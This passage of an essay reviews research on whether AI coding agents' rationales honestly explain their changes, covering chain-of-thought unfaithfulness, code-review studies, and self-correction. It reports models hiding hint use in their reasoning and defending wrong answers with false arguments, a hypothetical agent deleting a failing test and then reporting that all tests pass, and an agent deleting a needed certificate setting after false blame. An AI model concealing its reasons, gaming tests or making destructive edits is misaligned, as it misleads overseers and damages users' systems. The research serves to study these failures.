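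Experiments with planted hints are more worrying. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

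In another part of the study, the researchers trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do so on more than 99% of the questions. In five of the six settings, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of their reasoning, and they often built a false argument that the wrong answer was correct. This comes closest to what the pessimist fears, which is that an agent will choose an answer for reasons other than its merits and then defend it on its merits. However, training had rewarded these models for wrong answers, and ordinary bugs don't get into programs that way.

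Turpin, Michael and colleagues reported the same basic finding earlier, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Only one of the 426 explanations that the researchers reviewed mentioned the pattern. Those models are now outdated, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the problem persists in models that reason at length.

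Post-hoc rationalization has probably become rarer where nobody plants a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. Sometimes a model answered yes to both or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. They measured this kind of post-hoc rationalization at 13% in GPT-4o mini and 7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also the model that failed to mention three-quarters of the hints, so a model can be very consistent on ordinary questions and still not disclose a planted hint.

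All of these models are much weaker than the agents in use in late 2026, and I wouldn't apply any of the percentages to current systems. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, draws a more durable distinction between written reasoning that a model needs to get the answer and written reasoning that merely rationalizes an answer it could reach without it. If a problem is too hard to solve without writing out the steps, the text has to contain much of the real work. A model can follow a hint without writing out any steps, so it can easily leave the hint out of its reasoning.

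A rationale is on the unfavorable side of this distinction because the agent writes it after making the change, and no part of the change depended on it. The reasoning the agent wrote while working, which is in the trajectory, is likely to be a better guide than the rationale to why it made an edit.

A model's account may sometimes draw on its internal states, though. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran a test similar to the swapped photographs on Claude models. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's own reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident. But when Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the model's internal activity before the inserted word, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for it. So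 the model seems to check its earlier internal state in some way, which Johansson's participants mostly failed to do with their earlier preference. The ability is unreliable, since in a related test the best model noticed a planted concept only about 20% of the time.

### A sound argument can come afterward

The main reply to the pessimist is that an argument can be sound however someone came to write it. Mathematicians often find a result by guesswork and false starts, then publish a tidy proof that looks nothing like the route they took. Readers don't reject the proof for that reason, because they can check each step.

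David Parnas and Paul Clements defended a similar practice for software in *A Rational Design Process* (1986). In an ideal process, designers would derive a program step by step from a statement of what it must do. They argued that no real project works this way, because clients don't know exactly what they want, important details emerge only during the work, and people make mistakes. They still advised teams to write the documents that the ideal process would have produced, and to correct them as the design changed. A newcomer to the project needs to know what the program must do and why its parts fit together, which would be hard to learn from a full history of the team's confusion. Parnas and Clements pointed out that mathematicians polish their proofs in the same way.

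If they are right, readers have no reason to reject a rationale just because the agent wrote it after the fact or misdescribed how it arrived at the change. This reply applies to any claim a reader can test, such as "the routine executes every chunk of SQL". The fabricated factors in the prime-number experiment were also easy to expose, since anyone can multiply them.

But Parnas and Clements were defending documents that people would use and correct throughout a project. They wanted reviewers to look for faults in them and programmers to work from them, so a false statement would probably cause trouble that somebody noticed. They also wanted the documents to record the alternatives the designers had rejected, and why. An agent's rationale usually gets much less use. The agent writes it once, to fit code that is already there, and if nobody tests its claims, the rationale has no more authority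 than the reasons people gave for the wrong photograph.

The reply also doesn't help with statements about motive or effort. "I chose this approach because it was the simplest" may be a good argument for the approach, if it is in fact the simplest, but it is poor evidence of why the agent chose it. "I considered the alternatives carefully" isn't an argument for anything, and a reader can't confirm it from the code. A reader can check some claims about effort in the trajectory, such as whether the agent ran the full set of tests, but the agent's word adds little to that record.

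A rationale for a code change also differs from a complete proof because it almost never contains everything its conclusion needs. A reader can stop after checking every step of the proof, but checking every claim in the rationale is usually not enough. For example, an agent could truthfully write that all 40 tests pass after deleting the one that failed. A reader who checked that claim would find it correct, and would learn about the deleted test only by looking at the change itself or at the record of how the agent made it.

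## How written rationales affect authors and reviewers of code

Programmers were justifying finished changes to each other long before AI agents wrote code. In code review, colleagues read a change before it goes into the project, and the author can explain it to them first. In the best-known study of this practice, reviewers found far fewer defects in changes that came with an explanation. Writing the explanations may have helped authors find the missing defects themselves, but the explanations may instead have done harm by stopping reviewers from looking.

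### The Cisco study

The study finished in May 2006 and followed the makers of MeetingPlace, Cisco's teleconferencing product. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, 50 developers on three continents spent ten months reviewing every change before it entered the shared code, and the researchers collected data from 2,500 reviews. The researchers came from Smart Bear, which sold the review tool the developers used. Jason Cohen, who conducted the study, founded the company, according to AgileConnection.

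In about 15% of the reviews, the author had written notes to the reviewers before anyone else looked at the change. These notes were separate from the comments in the code. Reviewers found barely any defects in the annotated changes. Smart Bear hadn't expected this and saw two opposite explanations for it.

The optimistic explanation is that authors who retrace their steps for a colleague find many of their own defects and fix them before the review starts. The pessimistic explanation is that the notes narrow what reviewers think about. If the author notes that a line calls a certain function, the reviewer confirms that it does and never asks whether the program should call that function.

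The number of defects found can't distinguish these explanations, because it depends on two things:

defects found = defects present when the review starts × share of them the reviewer finds

Suppose an ordinary change arrives with 10 defects and the reviewer finds half, so 5 get through. In an annotated change, the reviewer finds only 1. If the reviewer still finds half the defects, the change arrived with 2 and 1 gets through. If the author fixed nothing while annotating, it arrived with all 10 and 9 get through. The reviewer finds 1 defect in both cases, so that count alone doesn't show how many remain.

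To decide between the explanations, Smart Bear read a random sample of 300 annotated reviews. In many of them, reviewers argued with the author's notes or raised consequences for other parts of the code. Smart Bear concluded that the optimistic explanation was right.

The sample shows that some reviewers still read critically when they had the notes. But a reviewer can dispute one note and accept another that hides a bug, and nobody reviewed the same changes without the notes for comparison. The sample is also weak evidence of how the notes affect authors, because a defect that an author fixes before submitting the change doesn't appear in the discussion.

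The full results appeared in a chapter of Jason Cohen's book *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*. Conley, then a master's student, went through that chapter in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*. He describes a random sample of 300 reviews in which reviewers found an average of 32 defects per 1,000 lines. They found none in 61% of the reviews, and the rest were spread evenly between 10 and 130 defects per 1,000 lines. When the author had added at least one note to a change, the defect rate was never over 30 and was most often zero.

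Zero was the most common defect count for changes in general, so the same result for annotated changes tells us little. It is more surprising that no annotated change had a high count. On these figures, roughly a third of all reviews found more than 30 defects per 1,000 lines, and about a third of the annotated ones should have too if they were ordinary changes. That difference is unlikely to be luck unless the sample contained only a handful of annotated reviews.

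The sample may have contained fewer annotated reviews than the article suggests. The article describes 300 reviews that all contained annotations, whereas Conley describes 300 drawn from all 2,500, of which about 45 would have been annotated. If both accounts describe the same sample, Smart Bear's case against the pessimistic explanation rests on those 45 reviews.

Conley also notes that the study counted as a defect any change to the code that wouldn't have happened without the review, which allows for a more mundane explanation. Reviewers often ask for a change because something confuses them, and a note explaining an odd-looking line may make the request unnecessary. The count would then fall even if the author had fixed no bugs and the reviewer had missed none.

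### Who chooses to annotate

The developers at Cisco chose whether to annotate their changes. Careful programmers are probably more likely to write notes and less likely to leave bugs, so their annotated changes could have been better even if writing the notes did nothing. Reviewers also found fewer defects per 1,000 lines once a change exceeded 200 lines, so if developers mainly annotated long changes, that alone would have lowered the defect counts for annotated changes.

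*Research Proposal #1* (Conley, 2010) objects that Smart Bear's evidence suffers from this selection bias and doesn't come from a properly controlled experiment. Conley suspected that the notes blind reviewers to bugs, and compared them to hearing a friend's interpretation of a difficult play before seeing it. To test this, he proposed planting several types of bug in a change, writing the kind of commentary an author might supply, showing the commentary to only some of the developers, and counting the bugs each group found.

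Conley seems never to have run that experiment. *Research Experiment* describes a different one, about teaching. Some of 30 students graded other people's programming assignments between two of their own, while the rest did a vocabulary exercise, and Conley looked at whether grading improved their code. His finished research paper, which he announced in *The Wisdom of Peers* (2010), is also about classroom review. But the objection doesn't depend on whether he ran the experiment, and Jason Cohen accepted it in an email to Conley, acknowledging that the conclusion didn't come from a controlled experiment and suffered from selection bias.

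Even if it had been run, the experiment with planted bugs would have shown only whether notes make reviewers miss bugs, not whether writing notes helps authors find them. To test that, a researcher would have to randomly assign programmers to annotate their changes or not, save each change before any annotation began, and compare it with the version submitted.

Conley searched the public review records of several software projects for cases in which the author had commented first, and sorted the comments by type. Some authors explained why they had made a change in a particular way or what a piece of code did, some asked for advice, and some had spotted a bug of their own and promised to fix it. This suggests that explaining their code does sometimes help programmers find their own bugs, although Conley found few annotated reviews and didn't count how many contained such a discovery. Jack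 Ganssle, an engineering consultant who reviewed Jason Cohen's book, thought that explaining a change in writing would make authors think harder and find their own problems, but complained that the book never made clear what "annotates" meant.

Whether the Cisco result applies to agents depends heavily on whether writing notes made authors more careful or careful authors were more likely to write them. Smart Bear believed that "requiring preparation will cause anyone to be more careful". But if voluntary notes were mostly a sign of a careful author, requiring them from everyone would remove that sign without making anyone more careful. Likewise, if an agent writes a rationale for every change because its instructions say so, a reader can't infer anything about its care from the fact that it wrote one.

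### What steers a reviewer's attention

Conley also suspected that any earlier review would spoil a later one. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested a similar idea with 85 developers. Each reviewed a short Java change containing three planted bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type. The researchers expected the comment to help developers find the other bug of that type and distract them from the unrelated one.

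In one version, the comment concerned a crash that occurs when code receives an empty value. Reviewers tend not to look for this because they assume that the code supplying the value has checked it. Of the 21 developers who saw the comment, 13 found the other bug of this type, compared with 2 of the 17 who didn't see it. Fourteen people in each group found the unrelated bug. That is a lower share of those who saw the comment, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and with groups this small the experiment could easily have missed a real distraction. In the other version, the comment was about a bug that reviewers normally look for, and it made no detectable difference to how many developers found either type of bug.

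So reviewers can make good use of what someone else has written. But in this experiment they read a comment identifying a fault in the code, whereas an author writes a rationale to show that the code is correct. The nearest equivalent in a rationale would be an admission, such as "I haven't checked what happens when this value is empty". Spadini and colleagues' result gives some reason to expect such an admission to help, especially if it names a problem the reader wouldn't have thought of, but no reason to expect the same from "this handles all inputs correctly".

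Reviewers also lose attention as they read through a change. Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) describes a study of 219,476 pull requests in 138 Java projects, in which the number of comments fell by around 16% with each successive file. At that rate, the fifth file gets about half as many comments as the first. Reviewer fatigue is probably part of the cause, though later files may sometimes deserve fewer comments. Jason Cohen's book recommends that authors use their notes to show reviewers which files to read first. Reviewers could then read the riskiest code while they are fresh, but they could also end up reading it last if the author misjudges where the risk is.

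### Explanations in pull requests

Despite these worries, reviewers have good reason to want explanations. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed 17 developers at Microsoft, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. They concluded that understanding the change is the key part of reviewing it. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for doing reviews, yet few of the comments concerned defects, and those mostly dealt with small, low-level problems. Reviewers who have to work out what a change is for have less time to check whether it works.

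In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), practitioners complain that AI-written code comes with no record of the thinking behind the design and no human author to ask, so they have to work out the intent before they can check the code against it. A rationale could supply the missing information if it describes what the user wanted. But if the agent misunderstood the request and its rationale repeats the misunderstanding, the wrong change will appear to match the intent.

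Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, looked for measurable benefits. From 22 guides for programmers, they drew up a list of eight things that a good description contains:

- the purpose of the change
- the reason it is necessary
- an explanation of the code
- links to related issues
- the type of feedback the author wants
- the order in which to read the files
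- an explanation of the tests
- screenshots, where the change affects what users see

They then examined about 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects, using data that ended in 2019, before agents. More than half of the descriptions gave a purpose and a similar share explained the code. Only 14% explained the tests and 6% suggested a reading order.

Most elements had a negligible relationship with how the review went. Explaining the code was associated with 12% to 20% higher odds of acceptance, and asking for a particular type of feedback with 64% to 72% higher odds. Requests for feedback were also associated with longer discussions and slightly slower decisions. This is mildly encouraging, because an author who writes "please check the locking" gets both more scrutiny and more acceptance. But the study is observational, and authors who know what to ask for may write better code.

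The study is limited evidence about rationales because it measured whether projects accepted changes, not whether the changes contained bugs. If a persuasive description got bad code accepted, that would count as a success. The study also had to leave out the reason for the change, the element on its list most like a justification, because the language model used to classify descriptions was right only 30% of the time when it marked a reason as present. Of the developers surveyed, 60% called descriptions very or extremely important, but people can value an explanation that makes them less careful.

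Research on agents' descriptions has similar limits. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) links clearer organization in agents' pull requests to reviewers' responses, but warns that the changes behind tidy descriptions may already have been simpler or better. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from agents with 6,618 from people, all from before August 2025. It scored how closely texts matched in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. Agents' commit messages, the short notes attached to each saved step of a change, matched the code better than people's did (a median of 0.72 against 0.68), but their descriptions of whole pull requests scored slightly lower (0.86 against 0.88).

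The second comparison matched each description with the commit messages, not the code, so an agent that made the same false claim in both would score well. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* found that 1.7% of agents' pull requests had descriptions that badly mismatched the code. The lower score for whole pull requests is still a mild warning, because in a rationale an agent has to argue that its steps add up to what the user asked for, and it can fail at that even if it describes each step accurately.

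All of this assumes that somebody reads the description. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research that found that many AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that other automated agents did much of the reviewing of the rest.

### When the explanation comes from an AI

No published experiment seems to have compared how reviewers judge the same faulty change with and without its author's explanation. The closest evidence comes from studies in which an AI gives an answer, with or without an explanation, and a person decides whether to accept it.

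In an early study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had people work on three kinds of task with an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

One explanation is that checking takes effort. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people engaged more with an AI's advice when it was easier to verify or when more was at stake. It also cites a review by Fok and Weld, who concluded that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. An explanation can help people find an error by pointing to something they can quickly check, but if it merely sounds sensible, it gives them a reason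 to stop looking.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations can have opposite effects on different tasks. In the first task, 27 participants had to work out the missing panel of a visual pattern. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation did not improve their accuracy, but their confidence rose.

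The researchers then turned to logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. They chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten, and gave different kinds of help to four groups of 20 people. The results for two of the groups were as follows:

| What participants saw | Accepted the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
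|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

In this study, the explanations helped people both accept good answers and reject bad ones, and the group that saw them scored above the AI's own 60%. This is the strongest evidence that explanations help reviewers, though it comes from small groups. People who saw explanations still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

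The difference may be due to the fact that an LSAT question gives all the evidence in words, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. It is harder to compare a verbal account of a visual pattern with the pattern itself. Code probably falls between the two. A reader who has a short function open can easily check a claim that it splits its input into chunks, but may need hours to check a claim that nothing else in the program depends on the old behavior.

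Other recent studies are mixed. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more without making them more accurate, and fewer people outperformed the AI when its explanations were persuasive than when they were neutral or absent. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that people who discussed a question with a model moved toward its guess less when the guess was wrong. So they had some ability to tell a good argument from a bad one, but there was no evidence that they ended up more accurate than the model alone. (The model was GPT-3.5, whose bad arguments were presumably easier to spot than a current model's.)

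*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a fact-checking experiment in which people could click to reveal two passages of evidence alongside the AI's verdict. Explanations didn't make participants over-rely on the AI, and participants often used the evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. This fits Fok and Weld's conclusion and suggests that a rationale should link to the test output or lines of code it relies on.

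In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people with Python experience nine small, real code changes, each with an AI reviewer's recommendation to accept or reject it. The recommendation sometimes came alone, sometimes with a list of reasons, and sometimes with both reasons and detailed explanations attached to the relevant lines. Average trust rose from 3.41 out of 5 with no explanation to 3.77 with reasons and 3.99 with the full explanations, although only the difference between no explanation and the full explanations was statistically reliable.

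People agreed with the AI most often, 89% of the time, when they saw the reasons without the detailed explanations. Gao and colleagues suggest that the extra detail may have prompted participants to question the AI more. The study doesn't show whether this improved their decisions, because it tracked whether people agreed with the AI, not whether they were right to. A long explanation could mislead someone into rejecting a correct recommendation. A mistake in the randomization also paired some sets of changes with some conditions more often than others. The study does show that people can follow a system less even when they trust it more, so a reviewer's stated trust in an agent's rationales is a poor guide to how those rationales affect the review.

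In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers often worried that over-reliance on AI makes review shallower. Respondents had useful strategies for the other severe problems they reported with AI in code review, such as imprecise comments, but not for this one. Handing the review to another model doesn't remove the problem. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that reassuring information that accompanies code can sway model reviewers too.

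## Whether models find errors in their own finished work

An agent that rechecks its own finished change has to realize that something is wrong, find where, and fix it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats these as three separate abilities: detection, localization and correction. A model can have one without the others. The agent in the database case might have suspected that its change was wrong without thinking to check how the routine splits up the SQL, or it might have found the fault and repaired it badly.

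### Early attempts

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023), by Xinyun Chen and colleagues, was an early test of the rubber-duck method on language models. It had models explain their own code line by line and then fix it. But the models also used the results of running the code, so any improvement can't be credited to explaining alone. If a model sees its program print the wrong number, it can tell there is an error before it explains anything.

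In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-correction without outside information. They asked a model a question, had it review its answer, and then asked the question again with the review available to it. On grade-school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 lost only about one percentage point on the word problems, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

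Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting gains on the same questions had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so the model never changed an answer that was already right. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the word problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with this method, but without the correct answers to guide it, the model changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

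*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a review by Kamoi and colleagues, found no earlier work in which models successfully corrected their own answers on general tasks using feedback they were prompted to give themselves. Self-correction did work when the model had reliable outside feedback, when developers had trained it for the purpose on a large amount of data, and on a few tasks suited to self-correction.

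### What training changed

Developers have since done that kind of training on a large scale. They train reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, on many examples in which a model makes an error, detects it and starts again.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) measured how much an error's location matters by placing the same error either in the model's own reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which it then answered. In the simplest example, a model whose reply began by saying that 1 + 1 is 3 stopped there without correcting it. When the user's message contained the same claim, the model replied that the answer is 2.

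Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply / accuracy when it is in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when the error is its own instead of the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when the error is its own would have a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models were able to correct the errors, since they did so when a user made them, but they mostly didn't correct them in their own replies.

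The blind spot seems to come from the training examples. Tsui counted words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" and "however". The typical example contained none in five common training sets for ordinary models, but 30 and 170 in two large sets written by reasoning models. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot even without this change.

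The early finding that models can't correct themselves is partly out of date. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also finds, in tests on common sense, mathematics and code, that newer models increasingly correct their own mistakes, especially reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, though each further round of correction helps less.

However, most of Tsui's errors were planted, and a model may find a planted error easier to spot than one it made itself. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if they came from a user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They probably didn't know enough to recognize some of the rest. A model that misunderstands what a routine does may misunderstand it again on a second reading, whoever supposedly wrote the code.

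A model can also reach the right answer without mentioning an error in its work. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong intermediate result in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. On 30 math problems, Qwen2.5-72B explicitly identified the wrong result 16.7% of the time, and 70.0% of the time when the researchers repeated the same claim in a block labeled as system memory. Yet the share of correct final answers didn't reliably change, because the model often worked out the right value again without commenting on the wrong one.

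That is enough for a math problem, where only the final answer counts. But an agent's mistake is in a file, and if the agent reaches the right conclusion without noticing that the file contradicts it, the file stays wrong. Failing to notice such errors may be mainly a problem for older kinds of model, since in a small check the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 identified the planted error every time.

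### A second look at finished code

A more realistic test uses programs that a model has just written. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote Python solutions to 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems, then each reviewed its own drafts and the other model's. The problems came out after both models' training data ended, so neither could have memorized the solutions.

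The reviewer saw the problem and the draft in a new prompt, without being told who had written the draft. It couldn't run the code, and it had to return either the original program or a corrected version. Hidden tests then checked whether each program was correct.

| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Faulty drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
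| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 fixed almost two-thirds of its own faulty programs just by rereading them, far more than the 2023 results would suggest. This shows that a model can finish work and leave in errors that it is able to find. Claude Opus 4.7 gained nothing from rereading its own programs.

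Xiang and colleagues think Claude Opus 4.7 had probably done more checking while it wrote. It took 86.2 seconds per problem, compared with 38.5 for GPT-5.5, so it may already have caught most of the errors that a reader could find without running the code. This is plausible, but time is only indirect evidence of checking. Claude Opus 4.7 was also better at these problems, which might explain the results for mixed pairs just as well, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A stronger reviewer can improve a weaker writer's draft more than the reverse, because a stronger writer's draft has few errors to fix and many working programs that a weaker reviewer could break.

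GPT-5.5 gained so much from reviewing its own work partly because 28% of its draft programs were faulty. It fixed 64% of the faulty ones and broke 7% of the correct ones. At those rates, self-review would break as many programs as it fixed if about 10% of the drafts were faulty, and would break more than it fixed if fewer were.

Xiang and colleagues read some of the cases by hand. In one, GPT-5.5 repaired its own program by restoring some deleted values and left the rest alone. In another, it removed a check from a working program, which made the program fail on an unusual input. They suspect that in harmful reviews the model tends to throw away a working design and start over, though they didn't measure how often this happened. Their prompt may have contributed to this, because the reviewer always had to write out a program and didn't have to decide first whether the draft needed changing.

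Not every fix shows that the reviewer found a mistake in the code's logic. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 fixed a GPT-5.5 draft by removing formatting marks that had kept the testing program from reading it. It isn't clear how many of the other fixes were like this.

Extra effort might also account for part of the gain. GPT-5.5 spent 67.9 seconds per problem writing and reviewing, and the study didn't test whether it would have done as well by thinking longer the first time. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison, using six answers per problem for each method. Copies of a model that criticized each other's answers got 83.2% of word problems right, while taking the most common of six independent answers got 85.3% right.

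The experiment's main limitation as evidence about rationales is that the reviewers didn't write any. The prompt told them not to explain themselves outside the code, so the experiment measured only the effect of a second look. Asking for an explanation might have changed the balance of fixes and regressions. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found that reviewers rejected more correct programs when they had to explain their verdicts and propose fixes.

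The reviewer in Xiang and colleagues' experiment also received the draft program in a new conversation, with no author named. But an agent that writes a rationale at the end of a task usually writes it in the same conversation as the work.

### Judging work in the conversation that produced it

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether the conversation makes a difference. They gave models reported bugs from real software projects and asked for patches, which are sets of edits meant to fix the bugs. The models then rated, on a ten-point scale, how likely each patch was to be correct. The researchers ran the projects' tests to find out which patches worked.

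A model rated its patch in one of three settings. In the first, it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. In the second, it rated the patch in its next reply, after the user asked. In the third, the user presented the patch in a fresh context, with nothing to suggest that the model had written it.

Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

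For example, suppose a model rates three working patches 9, 9 and 7, and three faulty ones 5, 3 and 2. Each working patch can be paired with each faulty one, making nine pairs. The working patch has the higher rating in all nine, so the AUROC is 1. If the model had rated the first faulty patch 8 instead of 5, that patch would be rated above the working patch that got a 7. The working patch would then have the higher rating in only eight of the nine pairs, and the AUROC would fall to 0.89.

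The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated a patch in a fresh context, 0.92 when the patch came from its own earlier reply, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. The chance of misranking a random pair of one faulty and one working patch therefore rose from about 1% to 11%. Ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones, so a developer who let the agent submit anything it rated 8 or higher would let through more faulty patches than they would expect from the fresh-context ratings.

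The patch's position in the conversation doesn't fully explain this. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as though they came from its own earlier reply, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. Khullar and colleagues compared many pairs of models and found the largest inflation when a model rated a patch it had written itself. Developers who test a self-checking agent on patches it didn't write could therefore overestimate how well it judges its own.

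Khullar and colleagues also tested whether the same bias appears when the user simply tells the model that it wrote the patch. For this they used insecure patches rather than the correctness test. They told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other, so the claim of authorship alone usually made little difference.

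They leave the cause open, but the difference makes some sense. When a user writes "you wrote this patch, please rate it", the model is still assessing text that a user gave it, which models get plenty of practice doing. In the original conversation, the patch is part of the model's own output, and a favorable rating is consistent with what it has already said. This fits Tsui's finding that ordinary models correct a user's error but carry on from the same error in their own reply. The patch's position can't be the whole explanation, though, because another model's patch in the same position usually got little or no inflation. In the correctness test, the bias was strongest when the patch was in the model's own turn and the model had written it.

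The bias is a problem for rationales written at the end of a run, because agents write them in the kind of setting where the models were worst at judging their patches. Giving the patch to a reader in a fresh context would avoid this, but then the reader would have to find the errors, rather than the agent finding them while writing the rationale.

Even the biased ratings contained a lot of information, since an AUROC of 0.89 is far better than guessing. The fresh-context score of 0.99 suggests that most of the faulty patches were easy to recognize, so the models might do worse in every setting on subtle bugs. The researchers tested single patches, not long sessions with many edits and test results.

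The study provides little evidence on whether explaining helps, because the prompts asked for a brief explanation in all three settings. The bias can persist when the model is asked to explain, but we don't know whether it would have been larger or smaller without that request. The model also gave its score before its explanation, so writing the explanation couldn't change the score.

### Abandoning correct work

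Agents may judge their own work too kindly if it goes unchallenged, but they can also abandon it too easily after a complaint. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this second problem on 365 tasks. In each task, the agent had correct work and records supporting it, then received a false claim that the work had caused a later problem.

The agent couldn't settle the matter by checking because it had no access to the decisive facts, which were in places such as another company's dashboard. It was supposed to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's certificate setting for a security error. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that the site needed this certificate for secure connections and had no replacement, but it deleted the setting anyway and took the secure site offline. Three other models kept the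 setting and asked the certificate provider to check.

Across 14 models, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax M2.7. It was 19.66% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.20% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Weaker models usually accepted the blame and then made the damaging edit. When stronger models damaged the work, they had often already cited the evidence that it was correct.

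The agent could find the correct reasons for the existing work in its files, and in many runs it stated them, but it didn't always act on them.

Agents didn't clearly do better with work they had just built and checked. Mao and colleagues compared fresh work, which an agent had finished in the same session, with work it had inherited from an earlier session. They conclude that agents protect fresh work less, but the results are mixed. Agents used the evidence less when the work was fresh, yet the average damage was slightly lower. The ten stronger models scored worse overall on fresh work, while the four weaker ones scored better.

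A model's verdict on its own finished work depends on the conversation as well as on the work. If no one objects, it may rate a faulty patch too highly, and after a complaint it may discard work that was fine. These agents behave more like someone who agrees with whoever spoke last than like the people in Tetlock and colleagues' experiment, who held to their positions once they had committed themselves.

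In Tang and colleagues' data on real coding sessions, most visible fixes followed a complaint from the developer. The agent in the database case did find its error once someone made it look, but the fixes in these sessions don't show that agents can tell faulty work from sound work. An agent that apologizes and changes its work after a complaint might have done the same if the complaint had been wrong.

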